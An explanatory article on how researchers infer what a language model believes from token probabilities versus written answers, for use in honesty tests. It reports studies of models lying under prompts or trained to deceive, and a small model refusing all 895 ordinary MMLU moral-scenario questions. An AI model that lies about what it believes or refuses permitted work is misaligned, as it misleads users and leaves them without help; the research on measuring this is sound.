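# Token probabilities and written answers as evidence of what a language model believes

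## What an honesty test has to measure, and the readouts available

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by repeating this step. Researchers who want to know what a model believes, for example about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, can look at the probabilities it gives to the rival answers or at the answer it writes when asked. A readout is any procedure that turns one or the other into a claim about what the model believes. Two readouts of the same model on the same question can disagree, in which case researchers have to decide which of them, if either, gives the model's belief.

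That decision matters most in an honesty test, which compares what a model asserts with what the testers found it to believe. The testers only need an answer that they can attribute to the model and that does not come from the assertion under suspicion, so "belief" need not mean anything like a human state of mind.

### Errors and lies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The definition does not depend on whether the statement is true. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and he believes it but is wrong, he has not lied. In Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade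 is with his cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so Ibbieta's statement is true, but he has still lied. A test that checked only whether statements were true would wrongly count George as lying and Ibbieta as honest.

Suppose a model writes, in advertising copy for a Sydney hotel, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it also answers Sydney when a tester asks plainly, the copy contains a mistake, but if it answers Canberra, the copy may be a lie. Checking the copy against an atlas cannot separate these cases, because the sentence is the same in both. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) bases its honesty test on this distinction, measuring accuracy by comparing a model's beliefs with the truth and lying by comparing its statements with its beliefs.

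Research that starts from lying also has to establish what the model believes. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates lying from hallucination, the field's term for false output that a model produces without any push to deceive. It defines the probability of lying as one minus the probability of a true answer when the model has an intent to lie, and applies this definition only to questions whose true answer the model knows. Without that restriction, a model that had never heard of Canberra would be counted as lying whenever it named Sydney as Australia's capital.

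*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) considers a model that developers have trained to claim that the sky is green. The paper defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the model lies only if it still believes the sky is not green. (This definition leaves out the intention to deceive, and because it requires falsity, it would not count Ibbieta's statement as a lie.) But the training may have changed the model's belief, so that it is now sincere and wrong, or it may have only linked one question to one reply, with no belief behind it. The model would write the same sentence in all three cases. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. This makes earlier results on detecting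 lies in such models hard to interpret.

In a separate set of tests, a prompt tells or tempts a model to lie about trivia. Cooney and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and they take the correct answer as evidence of belief. This is reasonable, but it depends on choosing written answers as the readout. Someone who used the model's probabilities instead might keep a different set of questions and count a different number of lies.

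### From probabilities to text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-token prediction with the fragment "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax raises the constant e to each score and divides each result by their total. This gives the next-token distribution, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real model computes a new distribution for each token it writes, over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

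To produce text, a program has to pick a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so here it writes "all" on every run. Random sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it writes "all" on about 44 runs in 100 and "that" on about 8. Most systems adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before softmax converts them. Without changing the network or its raw scores, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

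A written answer therefore depends partly on the sampler, though perhaps not by much at ordinary settings. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of the numbers that models favour when they have to choose one, computes the probabilities directly instead of relying on repeated sampling. A common sampler setting that discards the least likely tokens made the models' choices more uneven by a median of only 0.035 on a distance scale from 0 to 1. The paper also points out that sampling yields frequencies, not probabilities. If nine runs out of ten end in "Canberra", the probability could be 0.9, but it could also be 0.75 or 0.98.

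The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and, once "all" is added to the fragment, gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The string "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Such products shrink fast. In lecture slides, Jurafsky calculates a probability of 0.000031 for the sentence "I want english food" under a very simple model that looks back only one word. Researchers therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. For "all the" the sum is −0.82 + (−0.26) = −1.08, and the string with the sum nearest zero is the most probable. Every extra token lowers the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage against short ones regardless of their content.

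All of this applies to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually train it again on people's preferences between replies. This tuning changes the distribution a good deal. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on a set of mathematics problems, the tuned version of Google's Gemma4-31B gives its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 and the token ranked twentieth about three in ten million. The base version spreads its probability much more widely. Yet forcing the tuned model to open with one of the less likely tokens barely changed how often its solutions were correct. In that setting, the 0.995 describes how the model starts a reply and shouldn't be read as near-certainty about the answer.

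### Two separate choices

A researcher testing what a model believes makes two separate decisions. The first is whether to ask the model a question or score competing statements directly. The second is whether to read the result from the probabilities or from the generated text. A researcher can therefore ask a question and read the answer from the probabilities.

An example from Hu and Levy (2023), *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, varies the first decision and holds the second fixed. To test by direct measurement whether a model has learned English verb agreement, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Because both sentences begin with the same five words, the probabilities of those words cancel, and comparing the two verbs is equivalent to comparing the two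 strings. The researcher can instead quote the fragment in a question that asks which word is likeliest to come next, and again compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Hu and Levy call this kind of question about language a metalinguistic prompt. Neither procedure involves reading generated text.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) do the reverse in *My Answer is C*. They ask a model one multiple-choice question and read its answer in two ways. In their opening example, the most probable option letter at the start of the reply is C, but the model chooses A in the full reply.

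Crossing the two decisions gives a grid in which the common readouts find their places.

| | Read from probabilities | Read from generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Score rival statements, no question | Direct measurement | The model's own ending to an unfinished sentence |
| Ask the model a question | First-token probability; scored answer strings; P(True) | Written answer; stated confidence |

First-token probability is the usual method for multiple-choice tests. Suppose that, after a question with four options, a model assigns 0.60 to "A", 0.20 to "B", 0.05 each to "C" and "D", and the remaining 0.10 to openings such as "The" or "Sure". The researcher takes A as the model's answer. If the researcher rescales the probabilities of the four letters to sum to one, A has a probability of 0.67. With scored answer strings, the researcher instead computes the string probability of each full answer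 after the question, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney", and takes the most probable.

To measure P(True), a researcher gives the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True". A value of 0.9 would count as strong endorsement. The method is in routine use. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found it enabled in 23 of the 30 configurations of lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating how uncertain a model is.

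Stated confidence is a figure that the model writes when asked, as in "Canberra, 80% sure". The model generates the "80" as tokens, like the rest of the reply, and nothing forces that figure to match the probability the model gave to "Canberra".

Using a written answer as a readout requires deciding which option the text chose. For replies to opinion-survey questions, Wang and colleagues found that plain string matching identified the choice correctly 55% of the time, while a classifier they trained on hand-labelled replies was correct 99% of the time. Errors in this step can make a written answer appear to disagree with the token probabilities when it doesn't.

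The remaining cell, which scores the model's generated text without asking it a question, adds little. A researcher could have the model complete "The capital of Australia is" a thousand times and count the endings, but the counts would only approximate probabilities that the researcher could measure directly and exactly.

A written answer also leaves out information that the token probabilities contain. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), which had ChatGPT grade research on a scale from 1* to 4*, reports a reply that gave a score of 3 when the token probabilities were 90% for 3* and 10% for 4*, an average of 3.1. Another run of the same query gave 82% and 18%, but the written score was still 3. The change between runs is also a small reason for caution about token probabilities, because a commercial service can return different ones for identical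 requests.

### One output distribution

A model's written answer is drawn token by token from the same next-token distributions that the probability readouts measure, so the mechanism gives no reason to treat the probabilities as the model's private beliefs and the text as what it chooses to disclose. With greedy decoding, the first token of the reply is the most probable token. *MORABLES* (2025), a multiple-choice benchmark built on fables, accordingly treats the choice between the next token and the option probabilities as relevant only at temperatures above zero.

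When token probabilities and the written answer conflict, it is usually because they come from different points in the same process. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the prompt quotes a reading-comprehension question with options A to D, then asks how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. At the first position, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, put practically all its probability on "A" and about five parts in a trillion on the five permitted numbers together. The model then wrote "A", and on the next line "50". It had answered the quoted question before making the forecast. A program that rescales the probabilities of the five numbers to sum to one would produce an ordinary-looking forecast from those tiny values, while a person reading the reply would take the 50. The program uses the distribution from before the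 model wrote "A", whereas the model generated the 50 with "A" already in its context.

Hu and Levy argue that if language models have anything like the linguist's distinction between competence and performance, string probabilities are the natural place to look for competence, while replies to prompts are performance. This view is defensible for grammar, because a sentence's probability is fairly direct evidence of whether it is well formed. It needs more argument for facts, because a string's probability measures how likely that wording is to come next. Guo and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that this can be a poor guide to which answer the model favours, since generic phrasings take probability away from the intended answers. To avoid relying on outputs, researchers need other tools, such as the probes that Cooney and colleagues train on a network's internal activations, and these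 tools have calibration problems of their own.

In practice, the choice of readout often depends on access rather than theory. In 2023, two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users get the log probability of an arbitrary token from one of its models. In 2025, *MORABLES* could get log probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, and none from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it tried. An honesty test that has to run on every model, including closed ones, can rely only on the right-hand column of the grid.

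## How a probability over answer options is computed

A researcher who can see a model's token probabilities still has to decide which ones to compare. The answers to a multiple-choice question differ in length and in how common they are, and the model can also put probability on wordings that the question doesn't list. Researchers have developed several scoring rules to deal with this, which can pick different answers from the same model. In the formulas below, x is the prompt, a is a listed answer, and P(a | x) is the probability the model gives to a as the continuation of x.

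### Scoring the letter

The simplest rule is first-token probability, which rescales the probabilities of the option letters so that they sum to one:

p(A) = P("A" | x) ÷ [P("A" | x) + P("B" | x) + P("C" | x) + P("D" | x)]

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters takes one run of the model per question, and no option is penalized for its length because each letter is a single token. The original code for MMLU, a widely used benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, uses this method.

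Rescaling hides how little probability the listed options may have had beforehand, as in the forecasting example from Guo and colleagues. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 post about conflicting benchmark scores, describes a case where the correct letter is more probable than the other three but the most probable next token is "Zygote". Letter scoring marks the model right, while a program that checks the generated text marks it wrong.

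Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, measured how much probability the relevant answers receive before any rescaling. One of their prompts describes a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles and stops just before naming the colour of the marble drawn. The two colours named in each prompt together received between 0.30 and 0.54 across eight base models, and between 0.54 and 1.00 across the instruction-tuned versions of those models. Lovering and colleagues consider the split between the colours hard to interpret when the total is around 0.30, and start to take it seriously above roughly 0.75. Even when the total is high, the split can be far from the true odds. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 0.997 when the bag held 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones.

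### Scoring the answer text

The researcher can instead drop the letters and score the answers themselves. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of an answer, the rule adds up their log probabilities:

log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares different prompt formats. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, so the model scores each answer without the alternatives in its input. In the hybrid format, the prompt also lists the answers, but without letter labels.

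The program has to score the whole answer. The documentation for SGLang, software for running language models, gives an example where a faster rule fails because it chooses greedily, one token at a time. Given a prompt for a US president and the choices "Donald Duck" and "Millard Fillmore", the rule picks "Donald Duck", presumably because "Donald" is the more likely first token.

Scoring the whole answer still favours short answers over long ones, and the usual remedy is to divide by length:

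score(a) = log P(a | x) ÷ length(a)

Length can be measured in tokens, characters or bytes. *Multiple choice normalization*, a post by EleutherAI, the non-profit group behind a popular benchmarking program, notes that the program reports the byte-normalized version for all multiple-choice tasks as acc_norm. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, points out that normalizing by length makes almost no difference when the answers are single letters, but can matter when each answer consists of a letter and its text.

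Answers also differ in how common they are as strings, whatever the question. To correct for this, a researcher can score each answer a second time after a neutral prompt x₀, such as "The answer is:", and subtract:

score(a) = log P(a | x) − log P(a | x₀)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. Computing it takes additional runs of the model.

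### One question, three answers

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the listed answers are Sydney, Canberra and Wagga Wagga. All the numbers here are invented. "Sydney" is one token with a probability of 0.20. "Canberra" is two tokens, with probabilities of 0.16 and 0.95. "Wagga Wagga" is four tokens. The first has a probability of 0.03, but once the model has produced it, the remaining three have a combined probability of 0.95.

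| | Sydney | Canberra | Wagga Wagga | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 0.200 | 0.152 | 0.0285 | Sydney |
| Log probability | −1.61 | −1.88 | −3.56 | Sydney |
| Log probability per token | −1.61 | −0.94 | −0.89 | Wagga Wagga |
| Log probability per character | −0.268 | −0.235 | −0.323 | Canberra |
| Probability after the neutral prompt | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | |
| Probability with the question ÷ without it | 50 | 380 | 285 | Canberra |

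(The last row gives the PMI score before taking the logarithm, which doesn't affect the order.)

Dividing by tokens picks Wagga Wagga because the last three tokens barely lower the answer's log probability but count fully in the divisor. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects in this way and favours long answers. He proposes replacing the division with an explicit prior over answer lengths and computing the posterior probability of each answer, which requires no further runs of the model. Across the benchmarks he tried, his method left less length bias than raw or divided scores.

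The fact that Canberra is the capital does not alone justify preferring the rules that pick it, though benchmark designers often reason this way. According to EleutherAI, GPT-3's developers used the question-free correction on only three sets of benchmarks, and gave no reason except that it improved performance. Researchers still match the rule to the benchmark. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), for example, divides by the number of characters on five benchmarks, including MMLU, and uses PMI on three others.

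Choosing a rule by its accuracy makes sense for measuring the most a model can do, but in an honesty test it assumes part of the result. A model may really believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A rule selected for finding true answers will tend to credit that model with knowledge it lacks, and the tester would then count a sincere mistake as a lie.

Another drawback of PMI as a measure of belief is that it can rank a less likely answer above a more likely one. In the table it places Wagga Wagga well above Sydney, although the model is seven times as likely to answer Sydney, because the question raises the probability of Wagga Wagga by a larger factor, but from almost nothing. The scores also aren't probabilities, since they can exceed 1, as Qian and colleagues note. A tester can't tell from a score of 380 how strongly the model holds an answer.

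### Several wordings for one answer

The case for PMI comes mostly from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). One of its examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the choices "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The sensible choice is "Whirlpool bath", but a model that identifies a bath as the answer will put much of its probability on "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which aren't on the list. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" can score higher. The paper calls this surface form competition, because different strings for the same concept compete for a fixed amount of probability. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

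Holtzman and colleagues tested the scoring rules on 16 sets of questions. With the largest version of GPT-3, PMI had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% of the sets. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 33.2% with raw string probability, 43.8% with division by tokens and 58.0% with PMI. But no rule was best on every set. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy was 77.2% with division by tokens and 53.5% with PMI. On the easier half of ARC, another science test, raw probability was the most accurate, with 73.5% against 63.3% for PMI. The paper suggests that HellaSwag depends more on whether a continuation is coherent in itself than on how well it fits the passage, and PMI discounts that coherence.

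To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, they reversed COPA, a dataset of cause-and-effect questions. In the original version, the model chooses whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". The reversed version starts from each reason in turn and measures the probability of "the bar closed". The scored string is the same for every option, so wordings can't compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log probability of the reason from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but the log probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12 in the reversed version.

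This example shows the effect clearly, but the accuracy figures are less decisive. On the reversed questions, every rule except the one that ignores the question gives identical results, because the length and prior probability of the scored string don't vary between options. If competition were the main thing limiting the accuracy of raw string probability, removing it should have raised accuracy. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy instead fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that reversing the sentences made them less natural, which may have hidden a gain.

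A more direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that express an answer:

P(answer | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every string s that expresses it

Lovering and colleagues add up the probabilities of some of the ways to write an answer. For "red", they include "red" and "Red", each with and without a space in front, which the model treats as four separate tokens. The sum should also cover the different ways of dividing the same text into tokens. A model that normally produces "Canberra" as two tokens can also produce it as three, and each sequence has its own probability. Programs usually score only the standard division. Paraphrases are harder to list than variations in capitals and spaces, and someone has to decide whether "the seat of the federal parliament" counts as "Canberra".

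Summing over synonyms is sometimes unnecessary. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers, competition from those strings can't change which answer ranks first. A tester can check this without listing any synonyms. In the invented example, the unlisted strings total 0.62 and the gap between Sydney and Canberra is 0.048, so the ranking could reverse if replies such as "It's Canberra" had just 0.05 more total probability than their Sydney equivalents.

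### Preferences for letters and positions

Letter scoring avoids competition between wordings, because the model only has to name a letter. However, models tend to favor particular letters. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) documented this bias in 20 models. On 1,000 MMLU questions, with A, B, C and D each correct 250 times, the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving the correct answer to A on every question raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving it to D lowered it to 41.2%. The preferences varied between models, and GPT-3.5-turbo did best with the correct answer at C (74.2%) and worst with it at D (60.9%).

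These figures alone don't show whether a model favours the letter A or whichever option comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first answer, and then by removing them. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across questions grouped by correct letter. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the normal layout, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none, so most of the bias came from the letters. Position also had an effect, but it varied irregularly with the model and the task. Telling the model that the options were in random order didn't help, and asking it to reason step by step reduced the standard deviation only to 4.5.

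These models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the answer-moving test on current ones. But Lovering and colleagues found a preference for one position in somewhat newer models. Regardless of the stated odds, GPT-4o-mini often picked the first of two options, and Llama-3.1-8B often picked the second.

The standard correction is to ask the question several times with the answers in different orders and average the results. With K orders,

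p(a) = (1/K) × Σ P(letter of a in order k | prompt in order k)

Trying every order of four answers would take 24 runs. Zheng and colleagues instead rotate the list so that each answer appears once under each letter, which takes four runs. Suppose a question has two answers, and the model gives A 0.55 and B 0.45 when Sydney is A and Canberra is B. When the answers are swapped, it gives A (now Canberra) 0.75 and B (now Sydney) 0.25. The first run alone favors Sydney, but averaging each answer's probability over both runs gives Canberra (0.45 + 0.75)/2 = 0.60 and Sydney 0.40.

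Zheng and colleagues also offer a method called PriDe that needs less computation. It estimates the model's bias toward each letter on a small sample of questions, then divides that bias out of the answer probabilities for the remaining questions. To estimate the bias, they average each letter's log probability over all the rotations and convert the averages back to probabilities. Every answer appears under every letter, so the effects of the answers' content cancel and only the bias toward each letter remains. In the example, the bias is 0.66 for A and 0.34 for B. Dividing the first run's 0.55 and 0.45 by these values and rescaling gives Canberra 0.61, close to the average over both orders.

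PriDe assumes that a model's preference for a letter and its preference for an answer's content are independent and multiply together, and the corrected distribution is what remains after the researcher removes the letter's effect. The paper calls this distribution the model's "true belief about the option content", which claims more than the method supports. Averaging across option orders is also an imperfect measure of belief. Zheng and colleagues found that it noticeably flattened the distributions and sometimes overturned answers that the model had given with high confidence. A model that gives Canberra 0.95 in one order and 0.25 in the other averages 0.60, the same as one that gives 0.60 both times. A test that depends on how firmly a model holds an answer should therefore report the spread across orders as well as the mean.

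Researchers still guard against the effect. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) asks instruction-tuned Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models which of two sentences is better, and runs each pair in both orders. He adds up the log probabilities of the correct letter across the two runs, does the same for the wrong letter, and counts the model right if the correct letter has the higher sum.

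### How far the results move

Hugging Face investigated its leaderboard because the MMLU scores for LLaMA were well below those in LLaMA's paper. Three scoring programs were in use. The original compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, Stanford's checked the letter that the model generated, and EleutherAI's scored each letter together with the full text of its answer. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the first two programs gave 63.6% and 63.7%, while the third gave 48.8%. LLaMA led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under letter scoring but trailed it by 3.9 under full-string scoring. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole gap. EleutherAI's program has since switched to something like the original method.

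Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared methods on questions about irony, deceit, metaphor and other nonliteral language. They scored letters and answer strings, had the models rate each answer on a five-point scale, compared the numerical representations of question and answer, and classified freely written replies by hand. Letter scoring worked best for three of the four models. For the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, written replies did slightly better, and even string scoring beat letter scoring. For text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, the best method varied by question type. The choice of method appeared to matter more for weaker models, so the differences may be smaller today, but four models from 2023 and earlier are weak evidence for that.

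The choice of setup still has large effects in recent tests. Qian and colleagues evaluated six small Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. Two reasonable-looking setups ranked the models in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6, and the top model under one came last under the other. One setup used the cloze format and raw log probabilities, while the other used lettered options and divided log probabilities by the number of characters. The setups also combined scores across tasks differently, so the reversal can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone.

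Qian and colleagues also compared setups that differed in a single choice, judging them by how steadily scores rose during training, how far scores were above chance and how stable the rankings were. Among 13 Finnish and Norwegian models with two billion parameters, the cloze format won 76% of its comparisons and lettered options won 20%. For three larger models, with seven to nine billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Small models apparently haven't learned to match an answer to its letter, so they can fail with lettered options on questions they would get right in another format. These results come from unfinished base models, and the criteria measure how useful a setup is to developers, which isn't the same as how accurately it shows what a model believes.

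The effect of the scoring rule can also depend on the trait being measured. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared profiles from standard questionnaires with those from a different method across eight models. Switching from summed log probabilities to the average per token lowered one measure of agreement from 0.81 to 0.55 for a 40-item questionnaire about personal values, but only from 0.76 to 0.75 for a 44-item personality questionnaire. The paper's main finding, that the two methods agree less with each other than either does with itself, held under both rules. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) likewise found that models favored well-known wrong answers whether it scored letters or full strings. A result that holds under both rules is much easier to attribute to the model, and running a second rule on an open model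 takes little extra work.

### Access to the probabilities in commercial models

Most of these procedures require the probability of a string that the researcher supplies. Open models provide this, but commercial services at best return probabilities for the most probable tokens at each step of the model's own reply. In April 2025, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, ChatGPT returned probabilities for at most five tokens per step and Google's Gemini returned none. *MORABLES* obtained twenty from GPT-4o in the same year, so the limit may depend on the model or how it is accessed. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a mathematics benchmark from March 2026, scored answer strings for open models but used generated text for closed ones because their probabilities weren't accessible.

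These reports don't show what the leading commercial models expose now. Developers can also remove access. After Tsvilodub and colleagues had finished their tests, OpenAI switched off the two OpenAI models they had used. Anyone planning a test needs to check the developer's documentation for the exact model, and should save the raw probabilities while they are available.

A list of the five most probable tokens is enough for letter scoring if it includes all the option letters. If a letter is missing, the tester knows only that its probability is no higher than the fifth token's. Averaging over option orders also works, since it uses only the letters' probabilities. The tester can't score a string such as "Wagga Wagga" unless the model happens to write it, and can't correct for length or prior probability without string scores.

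If a service doesn't return probabilities, a researcher can estimate them by asking the same question many times. Zheng and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-turbo, sampling 100 answers to each question. With 100 samples, the estimate for an answer with a true probability of 0.5 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and an answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing.

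## When the first token and the written answer disagree

Letter scoring takes a model's answer from the probability of each answer letter as the first token, before the model has written anything. In an honesty test, the written reply is the statement being tested, so the letter-scored answer has to be comparable to it. If a tester takes C from the letter probabilities as the model's belief and the model then writes A, the test records a lie, even if the answers differ only because the model tends to start its replies with "Sure" instead of a letter.

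### Disagreement rates in 2024

In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues compared the first token with the written answer in six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three models from Mistral. They used MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a dataset based on Pew Research Center surveys. They wrote four versions of the instruction before each question. One asked the model to select an option, one added that it should give only a single letter, one told it to start its answer with a single letter, and one included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C". The researchers asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, using greedy decoding, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply.

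The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the first-token choice differs from the written answer. On the opinion questions, it was 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Telling the models to start with a letter, instead of just asking them to select an option, lowered the rate for five of the six. On MMLU, Wang and colleagues told the models to give only a single letter.

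| Model | Mismatch rate on MMLU | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Every model had lower accuracy under letter scoring than in its written replies, by up to 7.4 percentage points. But the gap in accuracy is a poor guide to how often the two readouts disagree. For the older Mistral 7B, they differed on 15.1% of questions while their accuracies were only 0.8 points apart, because each readout was right on nearly as many questions that the other got wrong. An honesty test compares belief and statement one question at a time, so these disagreements affect it even when the accuracies are close.

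*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) compared written answers with letter scoring and string scoring, using ten models on three benchmarks. The ranking of the three methods by accuracy varied. On MMLU, the 70B chat version of Llama 2 scored 55.5% with written answers, 56.6% with letters and 61.2% with strings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the same model scored 55.6% with written answers, 35.8% with letters and 34.6% with strings. Letters and written answers agreed more often on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, where agreement reached 93.4% for this model.

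Some of the disagreement could come from guessing, since a model that doesn't know an answer might guess differently each time. Lyu and colleagues therefore measured the overlap between the correct answers from each probability readout and the correct written answers. On MMLU, the overlap for letter scoring was 89.8% for the 70B chat model but only 44.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so guessing doesn't seem to explain all of the disagreement.

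The two papers give very different agreement rates for similar models. Wang and colleagues found that the first-token letter matched the written answer on about 49% of MMLU questions for the 7B Llama 2, while Lyu and colleagues found 81.4%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the difference is reversed: Wang and colleagues found at least 85% agreement, and Lyu and colleagues found 39.2%. The prompts differed, since Lyu and colleagues ended theirs with "The correct answer is" before reading the letter probabilities, and this may account for part of the gap. A mismatch rate describes a model together with a prompt, not the model alone.

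### Why the two readouts differ

The probability of a written answer is a sum over all the replies that express it. If x is the prompt and t is the first token of the reply, the sum can be split by first token:

P(reply chooses a | x) = Σ P(t | x) × P(reply chooses a | x, t), summed over every possible first token t

Letter scoring keeps only the terms in which t is an option letter, assumes that a reply opening with a letter goes on to choose that letter, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

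Suppose a model's first token is C with probability 0.05, A with 0.02, and B and D with 0.01 each. It opens with "Sure" with probability 0.85 and with the start of a refusal with probability 0.06. After "Sure", it goes on to choose A with probability 0.8, and B and C with 0.1 each. (These numbers are invented.)

| Opening | Probability | A | B | C | D | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An option letter | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | |
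| "Sure" | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0 | |
| A refusal | 0.06 | | | | | 0.06 |
| **Written answer** | 1.00 | **0.70** | 0.095 | 0.135 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| **Letter score** | | 0.22 | 0.11 | **0.56** | 0.11 | |

C has the highest letter score, 0.56, but the model chooses A in its written reply with probability 0.70. With greedy decoding, the model always writes "Sure" and then A, so this question counts as a mismatch in every run. The letter score correctly describes how the model would answer in the 9% of replies that begin with a letter, but those replies differ from the rest.

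A tester can sometimes rule this problem out without generating any text by checking that the gap between the top two options is larger than the total probability of all tokens that aren't option letters, as in the previous section. Here the gap is 0.03 and the probability outside the letters is 0.91, so the letter score doesn't determine which option the model would choose.

This check still assumes that an opening letter is a choice. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, point out that a reply can begin "A possible answer could be C", where the first token matches option A but is just the English article. They call this "misinterpretation", and use "misalignment" for replies whose first token isn't an option letter.

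### Refusals and leading examples

Refusals accounted for much of the disagreement on opinion questions. Wang and colleagues counted a refusal whenever the model chose the "Refused" option that Pew includes in its surveys or declined to answer. By this count, the 7B Llama 2 refused more than half the time and the 70B version refused less than 10% of the time. Letter scoring can include the "Refused" option, as theirs did, but it misses a reply that begins "I don't have personal opinions". Raising the temperature lowered the refusal and mismatch rates but made the answers less consistent.

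The smallest Llama 2 model also refused questions that have a correct answer. MMLU has 895 questions that each describe two short scenarios and ask whether the narrator did something clearly wrong in either. In an example reprinted by Lyu and colleagues, the narrator brakes hard to avoid a ball in one scenario and teaches children to play the xylophone in the other. The model refused all 895 questions in its written responses, but letter scoring still returned an answer to each.

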